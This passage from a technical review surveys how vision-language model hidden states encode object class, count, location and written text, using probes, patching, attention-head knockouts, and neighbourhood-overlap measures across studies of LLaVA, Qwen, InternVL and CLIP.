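| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Location | 47.0 | 0.3 | 45.2 |
| | Class | 65.3 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Location | 72.6 | 4.7 | 37.7 |
| | Class | 83.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 |

Shuffling all the tokens hardly affects the class score, and raises it slightly in LLaVA, but it almost eliminates correct bounding boxes. This is the clearest evidence that a model can use different features of the same tokens to identify an object's class and its location.

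The shuffle also shows what pooling discards. It lowers the location score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 35.3 to 1.9 but leaves the pooled vector at the language model's input unchanged. Class overlap computed from these vectors would therefore stay the same, as would the accuracy of any probe trained on them.

A single summary token can hold an object's location only if an earlier layer has written it there. A left-to-right model processes the end-of-image token before the question, so what that token holds can't depend on which object the question is about. Li, Koh and Du gave LLaVA-1.5 only CLIP's summary token and found that it seems to hold little of the layout.

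The location and class scores both depend on the tokens that show the object, which are about 8% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced these tokens with an average image vector, the location score fell from 35.3 to 5.9 and the class score from 58.1 to 19.4. Replacing the same number of random tokens gave scores of 35.1 and 56.6.

In another experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from inside an object into the area around it. The predicted boxes grew to fit the enlarged area, although its contents no longer made sense as a picture. They conclude that the models draw a box around whatever tokens belong to the object, and that the order of tokens within the object hardly matters. Their claim about order holds for LLaVA, but shuffling the tokens within the object cuts InternVL's location score almost in half, which is hard to reconcile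 with their description of the drop as slight.

They also trained linear classifiers at each layer to predict the row and column of every image token. In the image encoders, position was readable in the early layers but had largely disappeared by the last ones. In the language models, it was hard to read at first but became easier, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL. Corner tokens kept the strongest trace of their position, and the language model may use them to determine where each row begins. A probe on the encoder's last layer could therefore suggest that position information is lost, even though it becomes readable again in the language model.

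Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all later tokens from taking in information from the object's tokens, four layers at a time. This harmed both the class and location tasks most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL. Both tasks needed some of the same early layers, but location then needed further processing that class did not.

Patching individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention, gave a similar result. Most of the heads that mattered for either task were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. Yet the two tasks shared only two of their ten most important heads in LLaVA, and only one in InternVL. Switching off the heads most important for class also made the boxes less accurate, which suggests that the model has to recognise an object before it can find its edges.

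### How spatial relations reach the answer

The question's tokens matter more for relations between objects than for counting. Besides swapping hidden states at all layers together, Salazar and colleagues replaced them in Qwen3-VL-4B one layer at a time, which shows when the information moves. For each replacement they calculated

restoration = (p_patched − p_original) / (p_other − p_original)

Here, p is the probability of the answer that fits the second image, the source of the new hidden states. If p is 0.02 in the ordinary run on the first image, 0.92 in the ordinary run on the second, and 0.47 after the replacement, restoration is 0.5.

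For object names, replacing the image tokens had a strong effect at every layer, and replacing the question's tokens had none. For relations, the image tokens mattered only until the middle layers, and from there on the question's tokens mattered instead. In a late layer, the image tokens therefore still determine which animal the model names, but not whether it says the dog is to the left or right of the sign. A probe might still read the relation from the image tokens in that layer, but the model would not be using that information.

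In photographs, information about an object's position within the whole picture also moved to the question's tokens in the middle layers. Salazar and colleagues made the photograph pairs for both location tasks by mirroring pictures, so these results concern only left and right.

They also fed the model an image of random noise and replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens with those from a run on a real photograph. Choosing among the possible answers, the model got the relation right in 94.9% of cases, the object's position in 95.8% and its name in 81.9%. The question's tokens therefore hold the name as well, even though the model normally reads it from the image tokens.

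Salazar and colleagues used only pairs that the model had answered correctly, so their patching results show how location reaches the reply when the model succeeds, but not where it is lost when the model fails. In the photographs, when the prompt didn't list the possible answers, the model gave the correct location in only 55.7% of cases, compared with 22.7% without the picture.

### Information that does not reach the reply

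*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a failure to pass information on from a failure to answer correctly. The first picture has one marked point and the second has four, and the model has to choose the one that matches. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The task tests whether a model can find the point that corresponds to a given one, not whether it can say where an object is.

Zhang compared the reply with two measurements. The first, a linear probe at the answer position, uses only the information the model has there. The second, the region readout, compares the hidden states of the image tokens at the marked point with those at each candidate. It has an advantage over the model because the researcher specifies the exact locations to compare.

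The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column comes from images without drawn markers.

| Task | Correct replies | Probe at the answer position | Lead of the region readout over the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the copy of a squiggle | 41% | 64% | 36.0 points |
| Find the same point in another view of a scene | 77.0% | 80.4% | 5.8 points |
| Find the same part on another object of that kind | 43.8% | 43.3% | 16.3 points |

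For squiggles, the probe at the answer position does much better than the model's reply, and the gap remained when Zhang corrected for any preference the model had for particular answer letters. The result of the comparison has therefore reached the answer position, but the model fails to use it in its answer. The region readout's lead means little here, because the two squiggles are identical and the match could be found from the raw pixels alone.

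To check whether the model uses what the probe reads, Zhang removed that part of the hidden state in one test and made it two or four times as large in another. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. This is consistent with the model not using the readable answer in its reply, but other changes to this layer also had little effect. Even pushing the hidden state directly towards another answer letter changed the reply for only about 3% or 4% of the squiggle pictures.

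Models fail differently at matching parts. For example, if the marked point is on one dog's nose, the model has to find another dog's nose, which may look quite different. The probe at the answer position does no better than the reply, while the region readout clearly outperforms both. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B show the same pattern, with the region readout leading by 25.9 and 14.3 points. The image tokens hold information about the match, but most of it never reaches the answer position. Part of the lead may come from giving the region readout the relevant locations, so the lead isn't a precise measure of how much information the model loses before that point.

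A fine-tuning experiment supports this reading. The two pictures go through the encoder separately, so the language model must compare them through attention. Zhang found 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that do much of the comparison, and trained only the weights that determine what these heads attend to, about 0.02% of all parameters. Accuracy at matching parts between the pictures rose by 25 to 28 points. The image encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained the information needed for the new correct answers.

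## Do hidden states hold the text written in an image?

Vision-language models can transcribe signs and whole pages, so some of their hidden states must hold the text. The clearest evidence is that a limited set of attention heads moves the text from the image tokens that cover it to the answer position.

Reading a sign takes more information than naming an object. A label chosen from 300 equally common classes carries about 8.2 bits. A six-letter sign could hold any of 26⁶ strings, so identifying the right one takes about 28 bits. Two photographs of barbershops share a label even if one sign reads BARBER and the other reads SMITH. The sign may also cover only 20 of the image's 1,024 tokens.

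Letter order matters too, because TEA and EAT contain the same letters. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes units that respond to a letter anywhere in the word, and notes that such units cannot distinguish anagrams. Other units respond to a letter only at a fixed place in the word, often the first or last. The share of these position-specific units rose from 7.8% in an early layer to 37.3% in a late one.

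A correct transcription does not prove that a model detected every letter, since a model can predict much of a word from its other letters. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered words in documents and found that some models replaced up to 65% of the altered words instead of copying them. A model that turns BARBRE into BARBER may have lost the order of the last two letters, or may have kept the order and corrected the spelling.

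### Probes for letters and words

*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) probes image encoders for spelling. It renders single words as images and trains 26 classifiers at each layer, one for each letter, to predict whether the word contains that letter. Another probe predicts the word's length. As a control, the paper applies the same probes to blank rectangles as wide as the words. If a probe can predict the length from a rectangle, its success on words is not evidence of reading. The letter classifiers also don't test letter order, since even perfect ones would give the same answers for TEA and EAT.

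The probe in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) takes order into account. For each image patch, a linear classifier chooses one of 94 characters or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so the sequence B, B, blank, A, R, R becomes BAR. The probe cannot combine information from different patches, so it can recover the string only if each patch's hidden state already identifies the right character. A second probe adds a small network that reads along the sequence. If it does much better than the first, the characters are present but not neatly lined up with the patches.

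Whether a probe finds text can depend on which tokens it is given. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) probes an image encoder for single characters in "squint text", which people can read but models often miss. It compares probes given all the tokens, only those that cover the character, or an equal number chosen at random. The tokens that cover the character gave the best results at every depth, with a peak in the middle of the encoder. The random tokens did about as well as the full set.

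The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With all tokens pooled, the probe scored 0.707 for Chinese characters and only 0.555 for Latin letters. Pooling dilutes the Latin letters, which explains much of their low score, so the score alone does not show that the encoder hardly registers them. The step that merges neighbouring tokens before the language model changed the pooled scores by at most 0.018, so it does not explain the low score.

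A summary token such as CLS can also hold information about written words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer of several CLIP models, they trained one linear probe on the CLS token to predict the object and another to predict the written word.

The object became gradually easier to decode from the hidden states across the layers. The word was hard to decode in the first half of the network, but accuracy then rose steeply, and at the last layer the probe identified the word in more than 99% of pictures. The rise came just after the layers with heads that attend unusually strongly to text. A layer-by-layer curve for the object would therefore be a poor guide to which layers the word can be decoded from.

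But the probe only had to choose among 100 known words, which takes 6.6 bits. It could succeed by using a few letters or the overall shape of each word. The result does not show that the CLS token could hold an unfamiliar name or distinguish BARBER from BARBRE.

### Attention heads that copy text

To answer a question about text in an image, a vision-language model has to move information about the text from the image tokens to the answer position. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, looked for the attention heads that do this. They rendered long texts as images, hid a number or a sentence in them, and asked the model for it. They credited a head each time the model produced part of the answer while the head's strongest attention fell on image tokens covering the answer.

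They then switched off the 20 highest-scoring heads in Qwen2-VL-7B. Its score on questions about scanned documents fell from 76.3 to 59.7, while switching off 20 random heads left it at 75.1. Its score on a set of plain-text questions hardly changed, falling from 58.0 to 56.8.

Language models also have retrieval heads, which copy words from earlier in a text. Baek and colleagues concluded that the heads that read images are a distinct group. They measured the overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, and got 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 of the 20 best heads for transcribing text were also among the 20 best retrieval heads. Switching off those 20 retrieval heads raised the transcription error from 0.11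 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

Part of this disagreement comes from the measure. Baek and colleagues found about 91% more image-reading heads than retrieval heads, so their measure would give only about 0.52 even if the larger group contained all of the smaller one. This difference in size can't fully explain a value as low as 0.133. The two studies also used different models and different tasks, finding one hidden number versus transcribing a page.

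Huangfu and colleagues also tested what the shared heads pick up. They made 184 pairs of text images that differed in a single character. While the model transcribed one image, they kept the attention weights fixed but replaced the values these heads took from the character's image tokens with those from the other image. This multiplied the odds of the other character, relative to the original one, by nearly 90 on average. With random heads the factor was about 2, and with unrelated image tokens there was no effect.

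This is good evidence that the tokens covering a character hold its identity and that the model uses it. But the swap never made the other character the more probable of the two, so these heads cannot be the only route for this information.

*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) places the main bottleneck for reading at about half the depth of Qwen models. At layer 17, a single direction accounts for 72.9% of the variance related to reading. That is far too little to specify a string, so the direction may mostly indicate that there is text to read. Removing the signal at this depth improved counting by 4.3 points, which suggests that a model can lose much of its ability to read text and still count objects.

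### Reading objects with the same heads

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found that heads which read text from images (optical character recognition, or OCR) can also name things that aren't text. They studied Molmo2-7B, LLaVA-Next-34B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

To find the heads, they placed random English words on ImageNet photographs and had the model continue the text "Word:". They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token, which gives the probability that this output alone would assign to the correct word. Each head's score is this probability averaged over 1,024 images.

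The best heads were in the late layers. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top 10% with their averages, the models could no longer do the task. Doing the same to an equal number of random late-layer heads did less damage.

These heads attend to different things depending on the prompt. When the prompt was to transcribe the text in a cartoon, the two best heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitle. When the prompt was to name the animal shown, the same heads attended to the mouse. In Qwen3-VL-8B, when the heads were forced to attend to a bird's wing in a picture containing the word "bike", the model answered "feathers".

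Redirecting attention in this way requires a new run for every image token, so Feucht and colleagues built a shortcut. What a head passes on from a token with hidden state x is W_O W_V x, where W_V and W_O are two of the head's weight matrices. Adding up these products for the top 10% of heads gives one matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V

Multiplying a hidden state by L approximates the effect of all these heads attending to it at once. The logit lens then turns the result into probabilities for words. Feucht and colleagues call this combination the verbalization lens. It works on hidden states from any layer. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no training, although choosing the heads required labelled words.

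In a photograph of a sign, the lens gives "pathway" for an image token covering the word PATHWAY and "cloud" for one covering clouds. It does this from layer 0, where the image tokens enter the language model and the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. The image tokens therefore already contain information about words and objects, in a form these heads can use, before the language model processes them.

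The accuracy figures for the lens cover objects, while the evidence for words at image tokens is a set of examples. For each MS-COCO category whose name is a single token, Feucht and colleagues took the highest probability of that name at any image token. This separated pictures with the object from pictures without it almost perfectly at every layer. The lens was much worse at finding the object's outline, possibly because some tokens hold general information about the whole picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap with the true outline was 0.190, compared with 0.161 for the plain logit lens.

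They also used the lens in reverse to test whether the models rely on what it finds. L⁺, an approximate inverse of L, turns the output vector u for a word into a direction v = L⁺u among the hidden states. They removed the direction for one object from every image token and added that for another:

x′ = x − λv_old + αλv_new

Here λ measures how strongly x contains the old object, so tokens without it hardly change, and α sets the strength of the new object. After an edit replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a green plant stem. The edits worked best with α above 1, so the old object probably leaves traces outside the removed direction. The experiment edited only objects, not written words.

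All the test words were single tokens in the model's vocabulary. The experiments therefore show that the lens can return a familiar word as a unit, but not that a hidden state holds the word's spelling. A name like SMYTHE, which a model may have to write as several tokens, would be a harder test.

The results may also depend on the pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 93% of words placed on photographs but only 5% of words on a white background. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 89% and 7%. But in Huangfu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-2B transcribed text from documents with an error of about 1%, so its failure on white backgrounds is probably due more to the words being isolated or to the prompt than to an inability to read from a plain page.

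### Characters and filled squares

Models may also locate things better when those things look like text. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) drew 15 grids of 15 × 15 cells and asked three models to transcribe which cells were filled. One version showed filled and empty cells as the characters "#" and ".", and another showed them as black and white squares. Both versions were images, so the models had to process even the characters visually. Two further versions, one with square-shaped characters and one with the digits 1 and 0 inside the squares, were tested on only three of the grids.

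The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the filled cells. F1 combines the share of reported cells that were filled and the share of filled cells that the model reported.

| Model | "#" and "." | Filled squares | Square characters (3 grids) | Digits in squares (3 grids) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 76.6 | 85.7 |

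On average, 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a model that called every cell filled would have an F1 of about 42%, higher than all three scores for squares. Part of the gap could arise because adjacent black squares merge into one shape, but adding gridlines raised Claude's score only to 32.6%.

Levental suggests that the models behave as if they had one pathway for recognising text, which preserves positions well, and another for visual features, which does not. He stresses that this describes only their behaviour. He used the models through their public websites and saw only their answers, so the experiment is not evidence about hidden states.

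The image tokens might record every black square accurately, and the model might lose that information later, as happens in many cases of miscounting. Characters may also be easier because the model can copy them into its answer. A linear probe trained on an open model's image tokens to predict whether each cell is filled could show whether the encoder loses the squares.

### Written words that override the object

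In most photographs, class overlap doesn't show whether a layer holds the text, unless the text names another class. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh et al. with discovering that when they stuck handwritten labels on objects, CLIP named the label instead of the object. It also cites the SCAM benchmark, in which such labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

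Misleading words that Hufe and colleagues added to photographs lowered the accuracy of one of the larger CLIP models at naming the object from 79.8% to 51.9%. When they stopped a small set of text-reading heads from writing to the CLS token, accuracy on the altered photographs rose to 72.2%, and accuracy on the originals fell by only 0.2 points. Much of the misleading words' effect therefore came through these heads.

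In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found such heads without class labels. They broke each head's output down into many features and collected the images that activated each one. Some features responded to images with similar content, such as Siamese cats, while others responded to images that looked quite different and shared only similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Suppressing the heads dominated by writing features raised average accuracy on one set of pictures with misleading words from 57.7% to 75.3%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point.

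Liu and colleagues identified the text features by finding those whose images had low average similarity in CLIP's output. Shared writing alone therefore doesn't make two pictures close neighbours. A word that names a class can still move a picture towards that class. Suppose all 30 neighbours of a cat photograph show cats, but after someone writes "goose" on it, 18 show geese. The photograph's same-class share falls from 1 to 0.4. The size of this effect in real encoders is uncertain, because these studies compared pictures with captions, not with other pictures.

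If the encoder read the word "goose" written on a picture of a cat, class overlap would count this as a failure to recognise the cat. If a layer arranged the pictures made by Hufe and colleagues purely by the written word, overlap with the words as labels would be 1, but overlap with the object classes would be about 0.01, because each word appears on many kinds of object. If blocking the text-reading heads raised class overlap at the CLS token, the token would hold less information about the writing despite the higher score.

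The sign could likewise move the whippet photograph closer to photographs of barbershops, since "barbershop" is an ImageNet class. But the shop front could have the same effect, so a lower overlap would only be evidence of reading if the overlap rose again when the sign's text was replaced with something meaningless. If the sign said SMITH, the photograph's neighbours might all still be whippets even if the encoder read the sign perfectly.

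## What should be measured when more than the class matters?

Class scores are a poor guide to how well an image encoder counts objects, locates them or reads signs, so anyone who needs those abilities has to test them directly. Encoders that name objects equally well can differ by more than 30 points in answering questions about text. Even within one encoder, the best layer for one task can be a poor choice for another.

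### Does a good class score predict the rest?

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues connected different encoders to the same language model, Llama-3 8B. They left each encoder unchanged and trained the rest of the system to answer questions about pictures. The test questions came from the 16 test sets used in *Cambrian-1*, a 2024 study of vision-language models. Four of these sets test the reading of charts, documents and other text. They also trained linear probes on the encoders, one for ImageNet classes and one for segmentation (labelling every part of a picture with what it shows).

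| Encoder | Input width for questions, in pixels | ImageNet class | Segmentation | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 224 | 68.8 | 31.6 | 21.2 |
| DINOv2 | 518 | 86.0 | 49.0 | 21.2 |
| MetaCLIP | 224 | 86.4 | 38.0 | 37.3 |
| Web-DINO | 224 | 86.5 | 42.1 | 39.4 |
| Web-DINO | 518 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 55.1 |

DINOv2 and the 518-pixel Web-DINO differ by only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but Web-DINO is 34 points better at questions about text and DINOv2 is 6 points better at segmentation. I-JEPA is 17 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet but has the same text score as DINOv2.

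DINOv2 and Web-DINO learned by the same method, but Web-DINO has about six times as many parameters and learned from billions of web pictures. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, Fan and colleagues trained three smaller Web-DINO encoders for the same duration. The first learned from all the web pictures and scored 26.8 on questions about text. The second learned only from pictures that contain text, about half of the total, and scored 33.2. The third learned only from charts, tables and documents, 1.3% of the total, and scored 40.4. Scores on general questions stayed between 70.7 and 73.0. An encoder's performance on questions about text therefore depends heavily on how much text its training pictures contain.

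Input size matters too. Increasing it from 224 to 518 pixels raised Web-DINO's text score by almost 16 points and left its ImageNet score unchanged. But Fan and colleagues tested all encoders on ImageNet with the same settings, so we can't conclude that larger images don't help with recognising classes.

In the earlier study by Chandhok and colleagues, probes on the encoders of CLIP and ALBEF, an older image-text model, reach 98.9% and 98.5% on broad classes such as "dog" and "cat", but 93.5% and 78.1% on the number of objects. A harder class test would have hinted at this gap in counting, because ALBEF also trails CLIP on dog breeds and bird species, by 82.8% to 94.5%. However, neither class test would have predicted that both encoders score below 50% on spatial relations, where chance is 25%.

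Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, added a test of location called grounding, in which the model must find the object a phrase describes. They compared their own encoder, which learned to match pictures and videos with captions, with AIMv2, which learned to generate captions, and with DINOv2. They connected the best-performing layer of each encoder to two language models. The ImageNet column gives the accuracy of a probe with its own trained attention layer.

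| Encoder | ImageNet class | Text questions, Llama | Text questions, Qwen | Grounding, Llama | Grounding, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.2 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| AIMv2 | 89.5 | 48.9 | 66.0 | 36.1 | 67.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.8 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

With Llama, AIMv2 is far worse than DINOv2 at grounding, despite its better class score, but most of the gap disappears with Qwen. The encoder is the same in both cases, so AIMv2's low score with Llama can't mean that its hidden states lack the objects' locations. Question-answering scores measure what a particular language model learns to extract from an encoder. DINOv2's text score stays near 30 with both language models, which is better evidence of a weakness in the encoder.

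### The best layer for each task

Bolya and colleagues also compared the 50 layers of their encoder. The first three rows of the table come from unchanged hidden states. For the last two rows, they connected a language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 and trained the encoder further.

| Task | Best layer | Score at that layer | Score at layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an object through a video | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
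| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
| Segmentation | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Questions about text | 47 | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| Captions | 50 | 116.7 | 116.7 |

No single layer is best for all of these tasks, so a layer chosen by its class score will perform worse than the best available layer on most of them. The order in which the tasks peak across layers doesn't carry over to other encoders either. In DINOv2, tracking works best at the last of 40 layers and depth at layer 27.

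Tracking performance peaks early, and Bolya and colleagues saw why in the attention maps. The tracking test matches image tokens between video frames by similarity, without any training. Up to layer 32, each token attends mostly to its surroundings. From layer 33 on, all tokens attend to a few background tokens, which collect information about the whole image. That information helps with tasks such as segmentation, but it makes it harder to match a token with the same spot in the next frame.

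An encoder can learn an ability even if its last layer performs poorly on it. When Bolya and colleagues trained the encoder together with a language model, the last layer became the best one for every kind of question, including grounding, although the training data contained no grounding examples. They conclude that the training moved abilities from the middle layers to the end.

Training can also make a layer better at representing where objects are but worse at representing what they are. In one experiment, Bolya and colleagues trained the last layer to imitate the outlines drawn by SAM 2.1, a segmentation model. Performance improved on tracking and fell on the other tasks. The hidden states followed the edges of objects closely, but those for two cats in the same picture were dissimilar. Class overlap would probably be low for such tokens, even though they are very useful for finding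 the boundary between the cats.

### Overlap with other references

The simplest alternative is to keep the formula and change the labels, for example to the number of dogs. Other labels could also help explain the tokens where Serra and colleagues found high attention but almost no class overlap. In Emu3, these tokens specify the picture's size. If the pictures came in several sizes, these tokens would probably show high overlap with size as the label.

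When labels stand for quantities, overlap ignores how far apart those quantities are. If a photograph shows three dogs and all its neighbours show two or four, its overlap is 0, the same as if they all showed nine. It is useful to also measure the average difference in the number of dogs between a photograph and its neighbours, and to compare it with the average difference between random pairs.

A continuous reference avoids fixed categories. It gives a distance between any two inputs, so each input i has a list of k nearest neighbours in the reference, Nʳᵉᶠ(i), as well as one at layer l, Nˡ(i). The overlap is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

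χ = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nˡ(i) ∩ Nʳᵉᶠ(i)| / k

The chance level is k/(N − 1), as for layer-to-layer overlap. For location, the reference could be the coordinates of the dog's centre. This works for pictures of one dog, but with several dogs the researcher must first decide which dog in one picture corresponds to which in another. Counts are less suitable than coordinates for finding nearest neighbours because they produce ties. If 2,000 photographs each show three dogs, they are all at distance 0 from one another, so no 30 of them are nearer than the rest. For counts, it is better to treat all photographs with the same number as matches, as Serra and colleagues do with classes.

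*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much neighbourhood overlap depends on the reference. The study took 5,000 English nouns in eight language models and compared the neighbours of each noun's hidden state with its neighbours in several references. Two of these references came from the models' own answers. In the forced-choice test, a model was given a word with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. In the free-association test, it listed five words it associated with the given word. Two words were close in each of these references if the model tended to give the same answers to both. A third reference averaged the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

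With k = 5, the overlap was 0.20 for forced choice, 0.18 for free association and 0.51 for the average of the other models. The same hidden states can therefore look well or poorly organised, depending on the reference. Free association did worse in most of the study's tests, probably because the answers could be any words, so two nouns shared few of them. A low overlap can thus reflect a noisy reference. Large collections of human word associations could also serve as a reference, but they would test agreement with people instead of consistency within a model.

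At k = 200, the forced-choice overlap rose to 0.29, partly because the chance level rose from 0.001 to 0.04.

How the hidden states were extracted also changed the result. Hidden states from a single prompt containing the noun, such as a question about its meaning, matched the forced-choice reference best about 30% of the way through the network. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came at about 72%. They measured the match with a correlation over pairs of words, not neighbour overlap, but anyone looking for "the semantic layer" with either measure would have to choose how to extract the hidden states.

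Captions can serve as a reference for photographs, and Serra and colleagues used them to check their result for classes. A caption can mention the number of dogs, their positions and the words on a sign, but it may also leave these out. One person might describe the whippet photograph as "three whippets beside a barber's shop" and another as "dogs waiting on a pavement". If most captions resemble the second, we can learn little about number, position or text from overlap with captions.

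Web captions rarely describe layout. Chandhok and colleagues cite Kamath et al.'s finding that only 0.2% of the samples in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, concern spatial relations. Captions written for a research dataset may describe layout more often, but good captions still seem to require little reading of the text in an image. In Bolya and colleagues' experiment, layer 50 gave the best captions and by far the worst answers about text.

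A detail can also get lost when a text encoder turns the caption into a vector, as in the sentence tests by Rizwan and colleagues. Before using captions as a reference, a researcher could change "one dog" to "three dogs" in a few hundred of them and check how far the vectors move.

### Probes, single regions and interventions

Probes can find properties that have little effect on the distances between hidden states. For a quantity such as the number of dogs, a regression is often more informative than a classifier, because it takes account of how far off a prediction is. A common score is

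R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true number, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average number. Always predicting the average gives 0, and perfect predictions give 1. Suppose photographs show one to five dogs equally often, and the probe is right half the time and off by one otherwise. Its accuracy is 50%, but R² is 0.75.

A probe for number needs both a control task with random labels and a test on new kinds of object. If a probe trained on nine dog breeds also predicts the number of dogs of a tenth breed, the hidden states represent number in a similar way for all ten. If it fails, it may have learned a separate rule for each breed.

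Researchers should also check how much backgrounds contribute to class overlap. Chandhok and colleagues replaced objects in MS-COCO photographs with silhouettes and tested how well a probe on LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder could identify them. Accuracy was 77.5% on the original photographs, 63.7% for silhouettes in their original surroundings and 47.9% for silhouettes on white. When details of the object are missing, the surroundings evidently account for a good part of the probe's accuracy. The same test would show how much of a high class overlap comes from the objects themselves.

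Probing only the tokens that cover a small sign avoids diluting them with the other tokens, but it requires knowing where the sign is. It can also miss information that the encoder has moved elsewhere, such as the count that Hasani and colleagues found in background tokens. It therefore makes sense to probe random tokens and the full set too.

A researcher still needs patching or knockout to find out what the model uses. Patching is easiest to interpret when the two pictures differ in only one property. Even if the pictures show the same scene with one whippet and with three, the answer may change because of something tied to the number, such as the area the dogs cover.

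Knockout results hold only for the model as it was trained. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a narrow gate while hiding the end-of-image token, so the image information had to take other routes. After this training, blocking that token reduced performance only slightly, and the model's scores with all tokens visible were about the same as before. So two models can perform about equally well while depending on different tokens.

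### An example with four properties

An invented experiment can show how these measurements fit together. Suppose a researcher makes artificial pictures of animals from ten classes. Each picture shows one to five animals of one class in one quarter of the image, and a sign with one of five words. This gives 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 combinations, and 40 pictures of each make 40,000 pictures.

The 40 pictures of each combination differ in lighting, background and the size of the animals. Size has to vary enough that the number of animals can't be inferred from the total area they cover. The words are all the same length, and none names an animal.

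The researcher computes four overlaps from the same lists of neighbours, with k = 30, one each for class, number, position and word. Each picture shares its class with 3,999 of the 39,999 others, so the chance level for class is about 0.10. It is about 0.20 for number, 0.25 for position and 0.20 for the word. Every class appears equally often with every number, position and word, so a probe that recognises only the class can only guess the other three.

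All four overlaps can be high at once, because each picture has 39 others from the same combination, more than enough to fill its list of neighbours. If each overlap is 0.9, then 10% of neighbours differ in class, 10% in number, 10% in position and 10% in the word, so at least 60% match in all four. The layer then groups the pictures by each property, and one can read any of the properties from a picture's neighbours. The researcher should still compute the same overlaps on the raw pixels, because position in particular may already score well there.

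A second possible result is a class overlap of 0.95 with overlaps for number, position and word at chance, while linear probes read all three with 95% accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the overlaps would wrongly conclude that the layer had discarded everything but the class. Nearly all neighbours already have the same class, so class differences can't explain why the number overlap is at chance. Some other property, such as lighting or background, must determine which pictures of that class are closest.

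Because the design is balanced, the researcher can calculate how much each property contributes to the distances. For class, the share is

share = [(1/10) Σ_c ‖m_c − m‖²] / [(1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖²]

Here m_c is the average hidden state of class c, m is the average of all hidden states and xᵢ is the hidden state of picture i. The shares for number, position and word replace m_c with the average hidden state for each number, position or word. If number accounts for 0.5% of the variation and differences between pictures of the same combination account for 60%, a picture's neighbours will hardly reflect its number. A probe can still recover the number if that 0.5% lies along a few directions with little other variation.

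The next step would be patching, in which the researcher swaps hidden states between two pictures and asks the model for the number, position or word. For each picture, the collection contains others that match it in three properties and differ in the fourth, and these can serve as the pairs. To rule out an effect of lighting or background, the researcher should also swap states between pictures with the same combination of properties, where the answer ought to stay the same.

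In a third case, the overlaps are the same as in the second, but the probes do no better than chance. With 8,000 test pictures, guessing should give an accuracy for number between about 19% and 21%. This result is much better evidence that the hidden state lacks the number, but it applies only to the hidden state tested and to what a linear probe can read.

If that hidden state was an average over image tokens, the separate tokens may still hold the position and the word, and a non-linear probe may do better than a linear one. If the model names the correct quarter for 90% of the pictures, the information must reach its answer by some route that the researcher has not probed. If the probes fail on the separate tokens at every layer and the model's answers are no better than chance, the encoder has probably lost the property.

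A real layer could easily give a mixture of these results, such as high overlaps for class and position, a readable number and no trace of the word. Good results on such pictures would also need to be confirmed on photographs, where animals overlap and signs are small or blurred.

### What to report with a class overlap

Researchers reporting class overlap should name the labels and give the number of inputs in each class, the value of k and the chance level. They should also state which layer and token the hidden states come from, whether they pooled those states, and what distance measure and any rescaling they used. Schiekiera and colleagues, for example, subtract the average hidden state before computing cosine similarity, which can change the neighbours considerably.

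The report should also give the overlap at the input and in an untrained network, and warn readers if the class could be predicted from the background. Finally, it should list the content that overlap with these labels does not test.

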